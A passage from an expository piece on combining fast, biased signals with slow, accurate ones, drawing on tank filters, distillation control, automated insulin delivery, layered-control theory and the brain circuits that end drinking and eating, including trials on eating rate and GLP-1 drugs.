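1. It carries the last estimate forward and adds *q* to its error variance, because the level has had time to wander. Call the new variance *P*.
2. It computes a weight *K* = *P* / (*P* + *r*), where *r* is the error variance of the incoming reading.
3. It moves the estimate towards the reading by the fraction *K* of the difference between them. The error variance drops to (1 − *K*)*P*.

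With one pressure reading a minute, *K* settles at 0.48 and the standard error at 2.1 litres. Because a gauge reading arrives 3 minutes late, the filter uses it to correct its estimate of the level 3 minutes ago, then reapplies the pressure readings that have come in since then.

In this example, adding the gauge to the pressure sensor reduces the error variance only from 4.3 to 4.2 square litres. By the time an accurate gauge reading arrives, the drift and the newer pressure readings have made it nearly redundant.

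This changes if the pressure sensor is biased, for example if it always reads 5 litres too high. The filter averages away the noise but keeps the bias, so its estimate is also 5 litres too high. More pressure readings cannot help, because a tank with 5 litres more water and an unbiased sensor would produce the same readings. If the filter still treats both sensors as unbiased, adding the gauge only reduces the error to about 4 litres too high, because the filter still relies on the pressure sensor for everything that has happened in the last 3 minutes.

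The filter has to treat the bias as a second unknown. Each gauge reading is 3 minutes old, so the filter can compare it with the pressure reading taken 3 minutes ago. The level cancels in the difference, leaving the bias and some noise. After 40 comparisons, the standard error of the bias estimate is half a litre. The delay hardly matters here because a constant bias is the same now as it was 3 minutes ago. A slow, accurate signal can therefore be nearly useless for tracking the level and still be the only means of correcting the fast signal's bias.

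### Tray temperature in distillation

Distillation columns use this division of labour. A column separates liquids by boiling point as vapour rises through a stack of trays, and the operator wants a product of a certain purity. The purity analyser is slow, so plants often control a temperature partway up the column, as Joseph described. For a mixture of two liquids at a fixed pressure, the boiling temperature depends only on the composition. Benzene boils at about 80 °C and toluene at about 111 °C. A mixture of the two boils at a temperature in between, which shifts by roughly 0.3 °C for each percentage point of composition.

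Temperature is a reliable guide to composition only at a fixed pressure. A 1 per cent rise in pressure raises the boiling point by about a third of a degree, as would a change of about one percentage point in composition. A controller that holds the temperature steady will then adjust a product that was already fine. Plants can measure the pressure and correct the temperature reading for it, but a third substance in the feed also shifts the boiling point, and a pressure gauge cannot detect that.

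The usual remedy is cascade control, in which one controller sets the target for another. The inner loop is inferential, using tray temperature as a proxy for purity. Its controller holds the temperature at its target by changing the heat supply or the flow of liquid returned to the column. This corrects for most disturbances before they reach the product. The outer controller reads the analyser and shifts the temperature target when the purity is off.

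The outer controller has to make corrections slowly. If the inner loop follows its target quickly, the outer loop has the same delay equation as the tank with a late gauge. With an analyser that is 10 minutes late, the largest gain that avoids overshoot is 0.037 per minute, and about a sixth of the original purity error remains after half an hour. That is acceptable for a slow change in the feed. A disturbance that comes and goes within 10 minutes is over before the analyser shows it, so only the temperature loop can counteract it.

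Robots use nested loops for the same reason. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a learned policy that chooses a grasp or a movement, a local controller that carries it out, and a motor drive that regulates the electric current. When a finger touches a hard surface, the force may rise before a large model has processed another image, so the fast loops have to respond without waiting for the model. Filtering a fast sensor's signal reduces noise but adds delay, so too much filtering loses some of the speed that justified using the sensor.

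### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In automated insulin delivery, a program called the controller adjusts an insulin pump using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. Both the sensor and the insulin are slow. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which trails blood glucose by some minutes. Injected rapid-acting insulin takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to start working, peaks after an hour or more, and keeps acting for several hours. Glucose from a meal often reaches the blood faster than the insulin can act on it. If the controller responds only after the sensor shows the rise, most of its insulin will act late, and some will still be acting after the meal's glucose is gone.

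A meal announcement is a faster signal. The user tells the system that a meal is coming, often with an estimate of its carbohydrate, and the pump delivers insulin before the glucose rises. This is feedforward control, and it depends on the user's estimate. Systems that rely on announcements but automate the rest are called hybrid closed loops. Fully closed loops use no announcements, so they must infer a meal from the glucose trace.

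Unlike in the lion example, a needless response here is worse than a late one. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low glucose within hours, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered, while an hour or two of high glucose does much less harm. The threshold for a large dose on a suspected meal should therefore be high, although this makes a fully closed loop even slower. The programs also track insulin that has yet to act, which is a forward model in the sense of the last section. Without it, they would dose for the same rise in glucose several times.

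Trials usually report time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a systematic review, includes a 13-week trial that Wadwa and colleagues published in 2023. They randomly assigned 102 children aged 2 to 5, 68 to a hybrid system and 34 to standard care with a glucose sensor. Time in range rose from 56.7 to 69.3 per cent with the hybrid system and from 54.9 to 55.9 per cent with standard care. The adjusted difference was 12.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.5 to 15.3), or about three hours a day. Both groups had sensors, so the gain came from automation rather than better measurement.

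The Pancreas4ALL study tested meal announcements more directly. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes it as a randomised crossover study at a residential camp, in which 16 adolescents each spent three days in each of three modes. In one they entered the amount of carbohydrate, in another they announced the meal only qualitatively, and in the third they announced nothing. Average time in range was between 79.9 and 83.3 per cent in all three. Glucose below 54 mg/dL was slightly more common when they entered carbohydrate amounts, at 1.05 per cent against 0.0 per cent in the other two modes. Overestimating meals would produce such a pattern, but 16 people with three days in each mode are too few to establish it.

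The study tested feasibility and safety and was too small to detect a moderate difference between the modes, and meals at a camp are unusually regular, so the result doesn't show that announcements are useless. It does show that a controller using only the glucose trace can do well for a few days. For comparison, *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems*, a meta-analysis of 37 studies, reports an average for hybrid systems of 64.1 per cent in studies of young people and 70.8 per cent in studies of adults.

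Full automation may help most the people whose glucose is hard to manage in other ways. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports a crossover trial in 26 adults on dialysis, who spent 20 days on a fully closed loop and 20 on conventional insulin therapy. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8 per cent of the time with the closed loop and 37.7 per cent with conventional therapy. Participants could not see their sensor readings during conventional therapy, so some of the difference may come from the extra information available to the closed loop.

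### Pairing fast and slow sensors in theory

An engineer chose the two signals in the tank and the distillation column. Nervous systems also contain many fast, crude pathways alongside slow, precise ones, and a group around John Doyle at Caltech has asked why. In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019) start from the fact that a nerve of a given thickness can hold a few wide fibres, which conduct quickly, or many thin ones, which carry more information but conduct slowly. The group calls this a speed-accuracy trade-off.

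They model a rider who tries to stay on a trail while disturbances of up to one unit per time step push the bike sideways. The smallest worst-case error any controller can guarantee is

max(0, *T*) + 1 / (2^*R* − 1)

where *R* is the number of bits the nerve carries per step, and *T* is the total delay minus any advance warning. The first term is the error from lateness and the second is the error from coarseness. If each step of delay buys one more bit, and there are no other delays, the formula gives these errors:

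| Delay of the nerve, in steps | Bits per step | Error without warning | Error with 3 steps' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.07 | 1.07 |

A bump comes without warning, so the fastest nerve works best even though it can only distinguish left from right. The rider sees a bend three steps ahead, so the slower three-bit nerve works seven times better there than the fast one. A rider with one nerve of each kind does better than a rider with two of the same kind, and the group calls this gain a "diversity-enabled sweet spot".

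Gaze control uses both a fast, rough signal and a slower, more accurate one. When the head moves, a reflex driven by the balance organs of the inner ear steadies the gaze in about 10 milliseconds, using a nerve of some 20,000 fairly thick fibres. Visual tracking takes about 100 milliseconds and uses the optic nerve, which has about a million thin fibres. Readers can check the difference with their own hand. If they wave it in front of a still head, it blurs at one or two cycles a second. If they hold it still and shake their head, it stays sharp up to about 20 cycles a second.

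Nakahira and colleagues also tested the model with a steering game. When they delayed the display, made the wheel's effect coarser, or did both, the errors roughly added up as the formula predicts, though the averages came from four people. In another test, players faced bumps, a winding trail, or both. The error with both had a correlation of 0.57 with the sum of the errors from each alone. This is consistent with two separate loops but leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

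In *Internal Feedback in Biological Control*, Stenberg, Li and colleagues (2021) tested the benefit of pairing a fast sensor with a slow one. They simulated five quantities in a ring, each influencing its neighbours, in which disturbances grow unless a controller intervenes. The fast sensor immediately gave what was in effect the average of the five, while the slow sensor gave all five values three steps late. The penalty, based on squared errors, was 13.7 with the slow sensor alone and 2.3 with both. It was infinite with the fast sensor alone, because the five quantities can drift apart while their average stays at zero.

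The infinite cost arises partly because Stenberg and colleagues set the growth rate at the point where differences between neighbours begin to grow by themselves. At lower rates the fast sensor can stabilise the ring alone, and adding the slow one still helps, but less. The fast sensor was also incomplete rather than noisy, though the paper reports that noise does not change the main findings.

Pairing works only if the controller keeps track of its own actions. Suppose there is a single error of 1 that neither grows nor shrinks, and the sensor is one step late. At the second step, the sensor shows the error and the controller cancels it. At the third step, the error is gone but the sensor still shows it, so a controller with no record of its last action would cancel it again and create an error of −1. To prevent this, the controller subtracts its correction from the incoming signal. The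 Caltech group calls this internal feedback because information runs backwards from the controller's action side to its sensing side. When Stenberg and colleagues removed internal feedback from the ring, both the slow controller and the paired one became unstable. In a gentler version of the ring, a paired controller without internal feedback did worse than the fast sensor alone.

Li, Sarma and colleagues prove several such results for linear models in *Internal feedback in the cortical perception-action loop enables fast and accurate behavior* (2022). When the sensor is one step late and the error multiplies by *α* at each step, the best controller without internal feedback fails once *α* reaches 2. With internal feedback, the controller can cancel a disturbance completely in two steps at any *α*. They also derive the lowest possible error for tracking a moving object through two pathways,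 where the slow one covers the whole scene and directs the fast one to a small part of it. If the object moves up to 1 unit per step in a scene 64 units wide, and each step of delay again provides one bit, the lowest error a single pathway can achieve is about 7. Using a fast pathway that covers 2 units of the scene, guided by a slow one with a delay of eight steps, reduces the error to about 2.2, provided the background barely changes.

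These proofs show that any controller facing such delays, in a linear world, needs internal feedback to perform at its best, but not that a particular connection in the cortex supplies it. Li and colleagues propose that the many fibres running from motor areas back to visual areas carry predictions of the animal's own movements, and that the giant Betz and Meynert cells of the cortex serve as the fast pathway. Both ideas fit the anatomy, but so do older theories in which the backward fibres help to interpret sensory input. The paper suggests reaching experiments that could test its predictions, with targets that move unpredictably over a still background or predictably over a changing one. In *Internal Feedback in Biological Control*, a companion to the ring paper, Sarma, Li and colleagues (2021) extend the idea to bacteria and the immune system, where a quick, unspecific response allows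 time for a targeted one that takes days longer. They conjecture more generally that limits on components explain most of this complexity.

The fast signals in these models are coarse or incomplete, but none has a constant bias like the one that caused errors in the tank's filter. Real fast signals do have such biases. For example, new glasses change how far the image shifts when the head turns, so the eye reflex begins to over- or undershoot. The image then drifts across the retina, the slower visual system detects the drift, and the cerebellum adjusts the strength of the reflex until the drift stops.

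## How drinking and eating stop before absorption is complete

A thirsty mouse with access to water drinks roughly the amount it lacks in a few minutes and stops tens of minutes before that water changes its blood. The delay is even longer for food. After an ordinary meal, the human stomach takes four to six hours to empty, according to *Neural and hormonal mechanisms of appetite regulation during eating* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Satiation is the process that ends a meal or a bout of drinking, and satiety is the lack of appetite that follows. Satiation depends on early signals from the senses, mouth, throat, stomach and gut. Signals that arise before food or water reaches the stomach are called pre-gastric signals.

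### A drink, from the first lick to the blood

Neurons in the subfornical organ, a small structure deep in the brain, can monitor the blood because the barrier that shields most brain tissue is leaky there. One group of these neurons drives thirst, and stimulating it makes a mouse drink voraciously even when it has had plenty of water. In *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016) recorded from these thirst neurons in awake mice to test the textbook view that the structure passively senses the blood. They gave the cells a protein that glows when calcium rises inside an active neuron, and collected the light through an optical fibre. This method, fibre photometry, measures the combined activity of a group of cells but not the activity of individual cells.

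Injecting salt quickly raised the neurons' activity, and so did injecting mannitol, a sugar alcohol, at a matching concentration. The neurons therefore detect how concentrated the blood is rather than how much sodium it contains. A loss of blood volume or pressure also raised their activity, but more slowly and through the hormone angiotensin.

The neurons were highly active in mice that had gone a night without water. When the mice got water, activity began to fall at the first lick, and the neurons were quiet within a minute. Activity stopped falling whenever a mouse paused, and drinking ended just as activity returned to baseline. Yet blood samples at five minutes showed no change in the blood's concentration or volume.

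- When mice could see water but not drink it, activity did not change. Cues that they had learned to associate with water had no effect either.
- Licking an empty bottle several hundred times did not lower activity.
- Concentrated salt water lowered activity as fast as plain water at first, but the fall reversed after about a minute.
- Cold metal in the mouth lowered activity, while metal at room temperature did not.

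The fast signal thus depends on liquid or cold in the mouth. A second signal, about a minute later, reflects how salty the liquid was, and Zimmerman and colleagues suspect it comes from a sensor in the oesophagus or stomach. Together the two signals predict the effect of plain water well, but temperature biases the first. Thirsty mice drank until activity reached baseline, whatever the water's temperature. Each lick of cold water lowered activity more, so the mice stopped after fewer licks when the water was cold, although a cold lick delivers no more water than a warm one.

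The team used light to silence thirst neurons in dehydrated mice, to test whether this was enough to end drinking. The mice stopped drinking almost entirely, and began again about two minutes after the light went off. Silencing the same neurons in hungry mice did not reduce eating.

The same neurons also signal when to start drinking. When fasted mice ate without water, activity in these neurons rose as soon as feeding began and levelled off within 15 minutes, before the blood had become more concentrated. Silencing the neurons greatly reduced drinking at meals. This explains why animals drink with their food instead of waiting until it dehydrates them.

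### Sham drinking

An experimenter can remove the later signals by making an opening, or fistula, in an animal's oesophagus or stomach, so that the water it swallows runs out again. The mouth and throat still get their usual stimulation, but this is not enough to make the animal stop after its usual amount. *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* (Ryan, 2018) reviews such work and reports that animals with an open fistula drink considerably more than their deficit, and that many continue until they seem exhausted.

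This seems to conflict with the recordings, in which signals from the mouth quietened the thirst neurons within a minute. The likely explanation is that the mouth signal wears off unless later signals support it. Gargling water relieves thirst in dehydrated people for only about 15 minutes. The salt water test also supports this explanation, since thirst neurons became active again once the second signal arrived. Zimmerman and colleagues report no recordings from animals with a fistula, so the link between the two sets of experiments is an inference.

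Other experiments restored the later signals one at a time. Inflating a balloon in the stomach suppresses drinking, and so does filling the stomach with air or salt water, which suggests a signal that depends on volume. Putting water into the intestine of a sham-drinking animal reduces its drinking in proportion to the dose but does not stop it. Infusing water into a vein also reduces sham drinking, but by less than expected if the blood alone controlled when drinking ended. Each signal acts during part of the interval between the first swallow and the change in the blood. These tests are easiest to interpret when the animal is new to them, because repeated sham drinking also involves learning.

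The balance between the signals differs between species. Dogs, sheep, goats and camels replace a water deficit almost at once, while rats, horses and people may take several hours because they stop drinking early and make up the difference later. Drinking too much is also dangerous, since it can dilute the blood until the brain swells.

### The signals of a meal

The effect of eating is harder to predict than the effect of drinking water because foods vary so much in energy content. Butter holds nearly fifty times as much energy as the same weight of lettuce, and the mouth and stomach have to respond to both. Except for the last row, the delays below come mostly from recordings in mice.

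| Signal | Delay | What it predicts well | What it misjudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight and smell of food | acts before the first bite | the energy in familiar food | food that the animal never gets to eat |
| Taste and touch in the mouth and throat | seconds | that eating is under way, and how fast | sweet food without energy |
| Stretch of the stomach and gut | seconds to minutes | the volume eaten | energy density |
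| Gut hormones | minutes to tens of minutes | nutrients that have reached the intestine | food still in the stomach |
| Nutrients in the blood | tens of minutes to hours | what the body has absorbed | food still in the gut |

The sight and smell of food act on the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate appetite. Activity in its AgRP neurons, which promote hunger, falls rapidly when a mouse detects food, and falls further when the food is tastier or higher in energy. Thirst neurons in the subfornical organ showed no such response to the sight of water. Sun and colleagues say that circuits in the brainstem, rather than AgRP neurons, directly start and end a meal. These circuits combine input from the hypothalamus and the gut.

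Stretch matters more than nutrients for ending a meal in mice, according to the same review. But stretch is a weak signal early in a meal because the stomach relaxes to make room for food. The pressure inside it briefly drops when eating starts and rises only as food accumulates. The intestine then responds to nutrients and stretch by releasing hormones such as cholecystokinin (CCK), peptide YY and GLP-1. Some act on the vagus nerve, which runs from the gut to the brainstem, and others travel to the brain in the blood.

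### Pacing bites and tracking the amount

The vagus nerve delivers most of its gut signals to the caudal nucleus of the solitary tract, a cluster of cells low in the brainstem. In *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem*, Ly, Oh and colleagues (2023) studied two cell types there that reduce eating without making the animal feel ill: PRLH neurons, named after prolactin-releasing hormone, and GCG neurons, which make GLP-1.

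When the team infused a liquid diet directly into the stomach, PRLH neurons began to respond after about three and a half minutes, and their activity then rose with the amount infused. When mice drank the same diet, the neurons responded within seconds and fell back to baseline soon after each burst of licking. Their activity correlated best with the amount swallowed in the previous 10 seconds, not the total. Sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, had about the same effect as glucose when mice drank it, but no effect when infused into the stomach. In mice with a greatly reduced sense of taste, the response to glucose almost disappeared.

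Stimulating PRLH neurons while a mouse licked cut its average burst from 111 licks to 23, but the number of bursts stayed the same. Stimulating them only between bursts had no effect on intake, even though the mice received ten times as many light pulses. Silencing the neurons during licking made the bursts longer. Given two identical bottles, mice avoided the one paired with stimulation. The taste of food therefore seems to make continued licking briefly less attractive, which slows the meal. A pleasant taste also has the better-known effect of encouraging eating.

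GCG neurons began responding within a few seconds, took about 2.4 minutes to reach half their full activity, and then stayed active. Sucralose did not activate them, and taste-impaired mice still responded normally to glucose. Air or mannitol in the stomach activated them, which shows that stretch is enough. The neurons did not respond when mice had access to food for five seconds each minute, but with 60 seconds at a time, their activity rose with the amount eaten. After a ten-minute meal, the amount eaten explained 85 per cent of the variation in how active the neurons remained.

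Their effect on behaviour was similarly long-lasting. Stimulating them for an hour before food arrived reduced the mice's next intake of liquid diet from 2.5 to 0.8 millilitres, because the mice started fewer bursts. Stimulating PRLH neurons in the same way had no effect. In the rooftop tank analogy, PRLH neurons are like a dial that shows the current flow, and GCG neurons are like a gauge that shows how full the tank is. Both can be activated without any energy intake, PRLH neurons by sucralose and GCG neurons by air.

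### Brainstem activity that does not build up

Physiologists have long thought that as food accumulates, the stomach and intestine send stronger fullness signals to the brainstem, raising activity in the solitary tract, and that eating stops when that activity is high enough. Much of the evidence came from anaesthetised animals, brain slices or stains that show afterwards which cells were active. In *Cellular coding of ingestion in the caudal brainstem*, Ly, Yi and colleagues (2026) recorded from individual neurons in this region while mice ate. They used a tiny lens above the brainstem and held the mice still to keep the image steady.

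Infusing liquid diet into the stomach over ten minutes produced the expected pattern. Activity increased in 53 per cent of the recorded cells, took about three minutes to reach half its peak, and stayed high for tens of minutes after the infusion stopped. The team then matched each mouse's infusion to the amount and speed of a meal it had taken by mouth. The median cell responded after 4.8 seconds to food in the mouth and after 97 seconds to the matched infusion. Activity followed the total amount of food during the infusion but not during eating.

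In most cells, the slow response largely failed to appear during eating, even though food taken by mouth also reaches the stomach. Of the neurons that responded to at least one route, 42 per cent responded only to an infusion, 25 per cent only to eating, and 33 per cent to both. The gut's contents did not cause the difference, because the stomach retained similar amounts of a fat emulsion whether it was eaten or infused. Ly and colleagues suggest that eating by mouth makes these cells less sensitive to the gut, perhaps through nearby inhibitory neurons, but they have not tested this directly.

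Experiments tested whether the fast response needs gut signals. A drug that blocks CCK reduced the response to infused fat but not to swallowed fat. Cutting the vagus nerve on the recorded side, below its branches to the throat, reduced the share of cells that responded to injected CCK from 78 to 40 per cent. The share that responded to eating hardly changed, going from 62 to 55 per cent. After the cut, activity faded a little sooner once the food was gone, so the gut appears to prolong a response that the mouth and throat begin.

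Part of the fast input comes down from the hypothalamus. Silencing this pathway raised mice's intake of solid food from 0.17 to 0.31 grams but did not affect how much water they drank. The fast signals therefore help limit a meal.

The slower signals still play a part. The same amount of fat reduced later eating more when it went straight into the stomach than when the mice swallowed it, and GCG neurons respond about equally to both routes. But cells that respond to the slower signals now appear less common. During free eating, only 5 per cent of the activated cells were active solely after the food had gone, and another 25 per cent were active both during and after eating. The mice were fasting, restrained and drinking liquid food, and a longer meal of solids might engage the gut more. Zachary Knight's laboratory in San Francisco produced all three sets of recordings, so confirmation from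 another laboratory would be valuable.

Sham feeding, in which food leaves through a fistula, provides older evidence for the same conclusion. Ly and colleagues cite experiments in which animals still became partly sated without any feedback from the gut. One explanation is that animals learn from the delayed results of earlier meals how much energy a taste usually brings.

If most brainstem cells respond to the current mouthful, something else must combine the signals from successive mouthfuls over a meal. One candidate is a group of neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus of the midbrain. *Deep mining in the dorsal raphe* (Röhrdanz, Wulff and Balueva, 2025) describes how Chowdhury and colleagues found that these neurons, which make CCK, respond to nearly every stage of a meal. Their activity increased with the smell of food, with each pellet a mouse picked up, and with slow infusions into the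 stomach. Injections of several satiation hormones, including GLP-1, also activated them, while the hunger hormone ghrelin silenced them. Most of these signals probably arrive through other brain regions, since the neurons lack the main receptors for the hormones.

Stimulating these neurons made meals smaller by lengthening the pauses between pellets, without changing how often the mice ate. Stimulation just before a meal reduced eating for about half an hour. But the response to one pellet faded within 20 to 30 seconds, so the sum of these responses would cover only the last few pellets unless cells further along the pathway stored it for longer. The slow gut and hormone signals could supply information about the earlier pellets. Chowdhury and colleagues have shown that the neurons receive the right mixture of information, but not how the brain uses it to decide when to stop eating.

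### Why a delayed stop signal produces meals

Rats eat in separate meals even when food is always available. Zanutto and Staddon (2007), in *Bang-Bang Control of Feeding*, explain this with a controller that is either fully on or fully off, like the switch on the basement pump. The rat eats whenever a satiety signal is below a set point and stops when the signal rises above it. The signal reaches the controller through three leaky stores in a row:

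*V*₁(*t* + 1) = *a*₁*V*₁(*t*) + *b*₁*x*(*t*)

*V*₂(*t* + 1) = *a*₂*V*₂(*t*) + *b*₂*V*₁(*t*)

*V*₃(*t* + 1) = *a*₃*V*₃(*t*) + *b*₃*V*₂(*t*)

Here *x* is the input from eating and *V*₃ is the satiety signal. Each *a* sets how slowly a store leaks, and each *b* how strongly it responds to its input. The rat eats while *V*₃ is below the set point, *θ*. With the paper's parameter values, the stores lose most of their contents over about one minute, 74 minutes and three and a half days respectively.

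When *V*₃ falls below *θ*, the rat begins to eat, but *V*₃ keeps falling for a while because the food has so far filled only the first store. By the time *V*₃ returns to *θ* and the rat stops, the first two stores are well filled. They continue to raise *V*₃, and the excess has to leak away before the next meal. The lag therefore sets both the length of the meal and the gap after it. Tank designers try to remove this kind of overshoot, but in this model it creates meals. Without the lag, a pellet or two would push *V*₃ above *θ*, and the rat would nibble all day.

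Zanutto and Staddon cut off six rats' food for one, two or three hours each night, just as each rat was about to start a meal. The next meal was larger than usual, by about 76 pellets after a one-hour interruption and 126 after a three-hour one, as estimated from the best-fit line. Later meals returned to normal size. The length of the interruption explained only 13 per cent of the variation.

A more revealing comparison used interruptions and natural gaps that left the rats without food for a similar total time. The rats ate an average of 176 pellets after interruptions but only 71 after natural gaps, so time since the last meal cannot explain the difference. In the model, a natural gap ends as soon as the signal falls to the set point. During an interruption, the signal keeps falling below the set point, so the rat has to eat more to bring it back up.

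The model reproduced these results, though not all of them were predicted in advance. The longest gaps between meals were shorter than the original version implied, so Zanutto and Staddon added a ceiling to the satiety signal. They also made the set point fluctuate more for the comparison of natural and interrupted gaps. The model leaves out learning, the attraction of particular foods, and competition with other needs such as thirst.

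### Whether hunger has a set point

Zanutto and Staddon also proposed that the hypothalamus might supply their controller's set point, using hormones that reflect stored fat, and that the solitary tract might compare it with the satiety signals. Newer recordings make the simple form of this proposal harder to accept. Most of the brainstem cells that Ly and colleagues recorded in 2026 did not follow the amount eaten, so they could not be holding *V*₃, a role that GCG neurons fit better.

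Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about brain algorithms on the forum LessWrong, objects more generally that he sees no clear set point, comparator or error signal in the AgRP neuron system, though he accepts that it is feedback control. In a textbook controller, the comparator subtracts the measurement from a stored target, the set point, and the resulting error signal drives the action. AgRP neurons respond to several signals. An empty stomach excites them through ghrelin, while a full gut inhibits them through peptide YY and body fat inhibits them through leptin. Their output affects pain tolerance and heat production as well as hunger. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes points to the older idea of a "settling point".

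A leaky tank shows the difference. Suppose water enters at a constant rate *r*, and the tank loses a fraction *k* of its contents each minute. The level changes as

d*x*/d*t* = *r* − *kx*

and settles at *r*/*k*. If someone removes a few litres, the level returns, even though nothing in the tank stores a target. But if the inflow doubles, the settled level doubles too, whereas a controller with a fixed target would bring the level back to where it was. To distinguish a set point from a settling point, an experimenter therefore has to make a lasting change in the conditions. A brief interruption, such as a few hours without food, isn't enough.

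The objection weakens the inference from the behaviour to a particular piece of anatomy, but it doesn't refute the on-off model as a description of when rats eat. Several opposing inputs can produce a threshold without a separate part for each term in the equation. Thirst is closer to the textbook diagram. The subfornical neurons combine information about the state of the blood with the expected effect of the current drink. Their activity returns to baseline as drinking ends, much as an error signal would.

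### Eating faster than the signals build up

Food that needs little chewing can reach the stomach in large amounts before the slower signals respond. Teams at Wageningen University in the Netherlands have tested this by giving people foods with different textures and letting them eat as much as they liked. *Consistent effect of eating rate on food and energy intake* cites an earlier trial by Teo and colleagues in which people ate 21 per cent less food and took in 26 per cent less energy at meals with textures that slowed their eating. Such short trials don't show whether people make up the difference later.

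Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, followed 41 adults through two 14-day diets, one with textures that people eat slowly and one with textures they eat quickly. Nearly all the food in both was ultra-processed, meaning industrial products made largely from extracted or altered ingredients. The diets had the same energy per gram, and the participants liked them equally. Eating rates differed by 43 per cent on average. On the slow diet, people consumed 264 grams less food and 369 fewer kilocalories a day (95 per cent confidence interval 221 to 517), a 14 per cent reduction in energy intake. The difference did not shrink over the two weeks.

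Participants reported almost the same hunger and fullness on both diets, although they ate less on the slow one. The main weakness of the trial is that fat supplied 33 per cent of the energy served on the fast diet and 22 per cent on the slow one. Adjusting for fat left a difference of 310 kilocalories, so fat probably explains only a small part of the effect. Body weight did not differ detectably between the diets, though body fat fell by 0.43 kilograms on the slow one. This fat loss is plausible because the total energy difference over two weeks corresponds to roughly two-thirds of a kilogram of fat.

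A smaller trial found a weaker effect. In *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, van Bruinessen, Heuven and colleagues (2026) gave 20 adults breakfasts and dinners textured to be eaten slowly or quickly for 11 days, with the same fixed lunch on both diets. People ate 32 per cent more slowly on the slow diet and consumed 6 per cent less food by weight, but their energy intake did not differ significantly. The trial changed only two meals a day and was designed to detect a difference of about 200 kilocalories, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Together, the two trials give good evidence that texture changes how much food people eat over a couple of weeks, but weaker evidence about how much this reduces energy intake in an ordinary mixture of meals.

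Food that takes longer to eat is more filling, possibly because gut signals have more time to arrive before the meal ends, or because each gram spends longer in the mouth and so produces more pre-gastric signal. The review *Effects of Oro-Sensory Exposure on Satiation and Underlying Neurophysiological Mechanisms* reports that nobody has established the precise mechanism. Texture changes both the length of the meal and the time each gram spends in the mouth, so these trials cannot separate the two explanations. A trial that added pauses between bites of the same food would slow the meal without increasing the chewing each gram requires.

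### Dense food and sweeteners

A volume signal underestimates the energy in energy-dense food. The best-known trial in which this may have happened is by Hall and colleagues (2019), who gave 20 adults an ultra-processed diet and an unprocessed diet for two weeks each. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, 2026) recounts that participants ate 508 kilocalories more a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, and lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed one. The researchers had matched the diets for overall energy density, but partly through drinks. Without drinks, the ultra-processed diet had 1.36 kilocalories per gram and the unprocessed diet had 1.09, according to *Toward a science-based classification of processed foods to support meaningful research*. Someone who stopped at the same weight of food on each diet would get about 25 per cent more energy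 from the ultra-processed one.

Nutrition Insight's *Unprocessed diets lead to eating more foods but fewer calories* reports Brunstrom's reanalysis, which found that people ate about 57 per cent more food by weight on the unprocessed diet but took in less energy. If the stop signal depended on weight alone, they would have eaten the same weight on both diets. Either people adjusted partly for the energy or nutrients in their food, or the large helpings of fruit and vegetables produced less satiation per gram. Brunstrom favours a form of "nutritional intelligence", in which people choose foods partly for their vitamins and minerals.

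Eating speed also makes the trial harder to interpret. Van Bruinessen and colleagues report energy intakes of 48 kilocalories a minute on the ultra-processed diet and 31 on the unprocessed one. The overshoot formula implies that a stop signal would have to come about ten minutes late at each of three meals for speed alone to explain the whole 508-kilocalorie difference. Brainstem cells first respond to a stomach infusion much sooner than that, although some take longer to reach their peak. A late stop signal could therefore account for part of the difference, but the trial changed too many things at once to show how much.

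Non-caloric sweeteners produce the opposite error, because the mouth signals food but no energy follows. In the 2026 recordings, sucralose activated 61 per cent of the brainstem cells and a real liquid diet activated 58 per cent. PRLH neurons also respond to sucralose, so it can briefly slow licking. GCG neurons do not, so an animal that has had only sucralose lacks their lasting contribution to satiety. These results come from the first minutes of drinking in mice, so they don't show whether sweeteners help people eat less over weeks or months.

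Diet can also damage the circuit that carries these signals, whereas sucralose triggers a misleading signal in a healthy circuit. Sun and colleagues report that a long-term high-fat diet makes some vagal neurons less sensitive to CCK, and that rodents made obese by such a diet show weaker brainstem responses after meals. The same amount of food then produces a smaller stop signal.

### What GLP-1 drugs do to the stop signal

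Natural GLP-1 breaks down within minutes, so its level reflects recent eating. Drugs such as liraglutide and semaglutide activate the same receptors for far longer, up to days at a time, whether or not the person has eaten. In effect, they keep part of the stop signal on between meals. Sun and colleagues report that liraglutide still suppressed appetite in mice when researchers silenced the vagal fibres that sense stomach stretch, so the drug doesn't need those fibres. Ly and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the lasting effect of GCG neurons, which release GLP-1 in the brain, may also be a clue to why the drugs work.

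In the on-off model, if a drug adds a constant *c* to the satiety signal, the animal eats only while *V*₃ + *c* < *θ*, which is the same as lowering the set point to *θ* − *c*. Average intake is proportional to the average of *V*₃, which stays close to the set point, so a *c* equal to a tenth of *θ* would cut intake by about 10 per cent. Zanutto and Staddon also assume that the set point rises as fat stores shrink. If so, weight loss would gradually raise *θ* and cancel part of the drug's effect. After the drug was stopped, the animal would have a higher set point and a larger appetite than before treatment until it regained the fat.

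## How delayed results correct the fast signals

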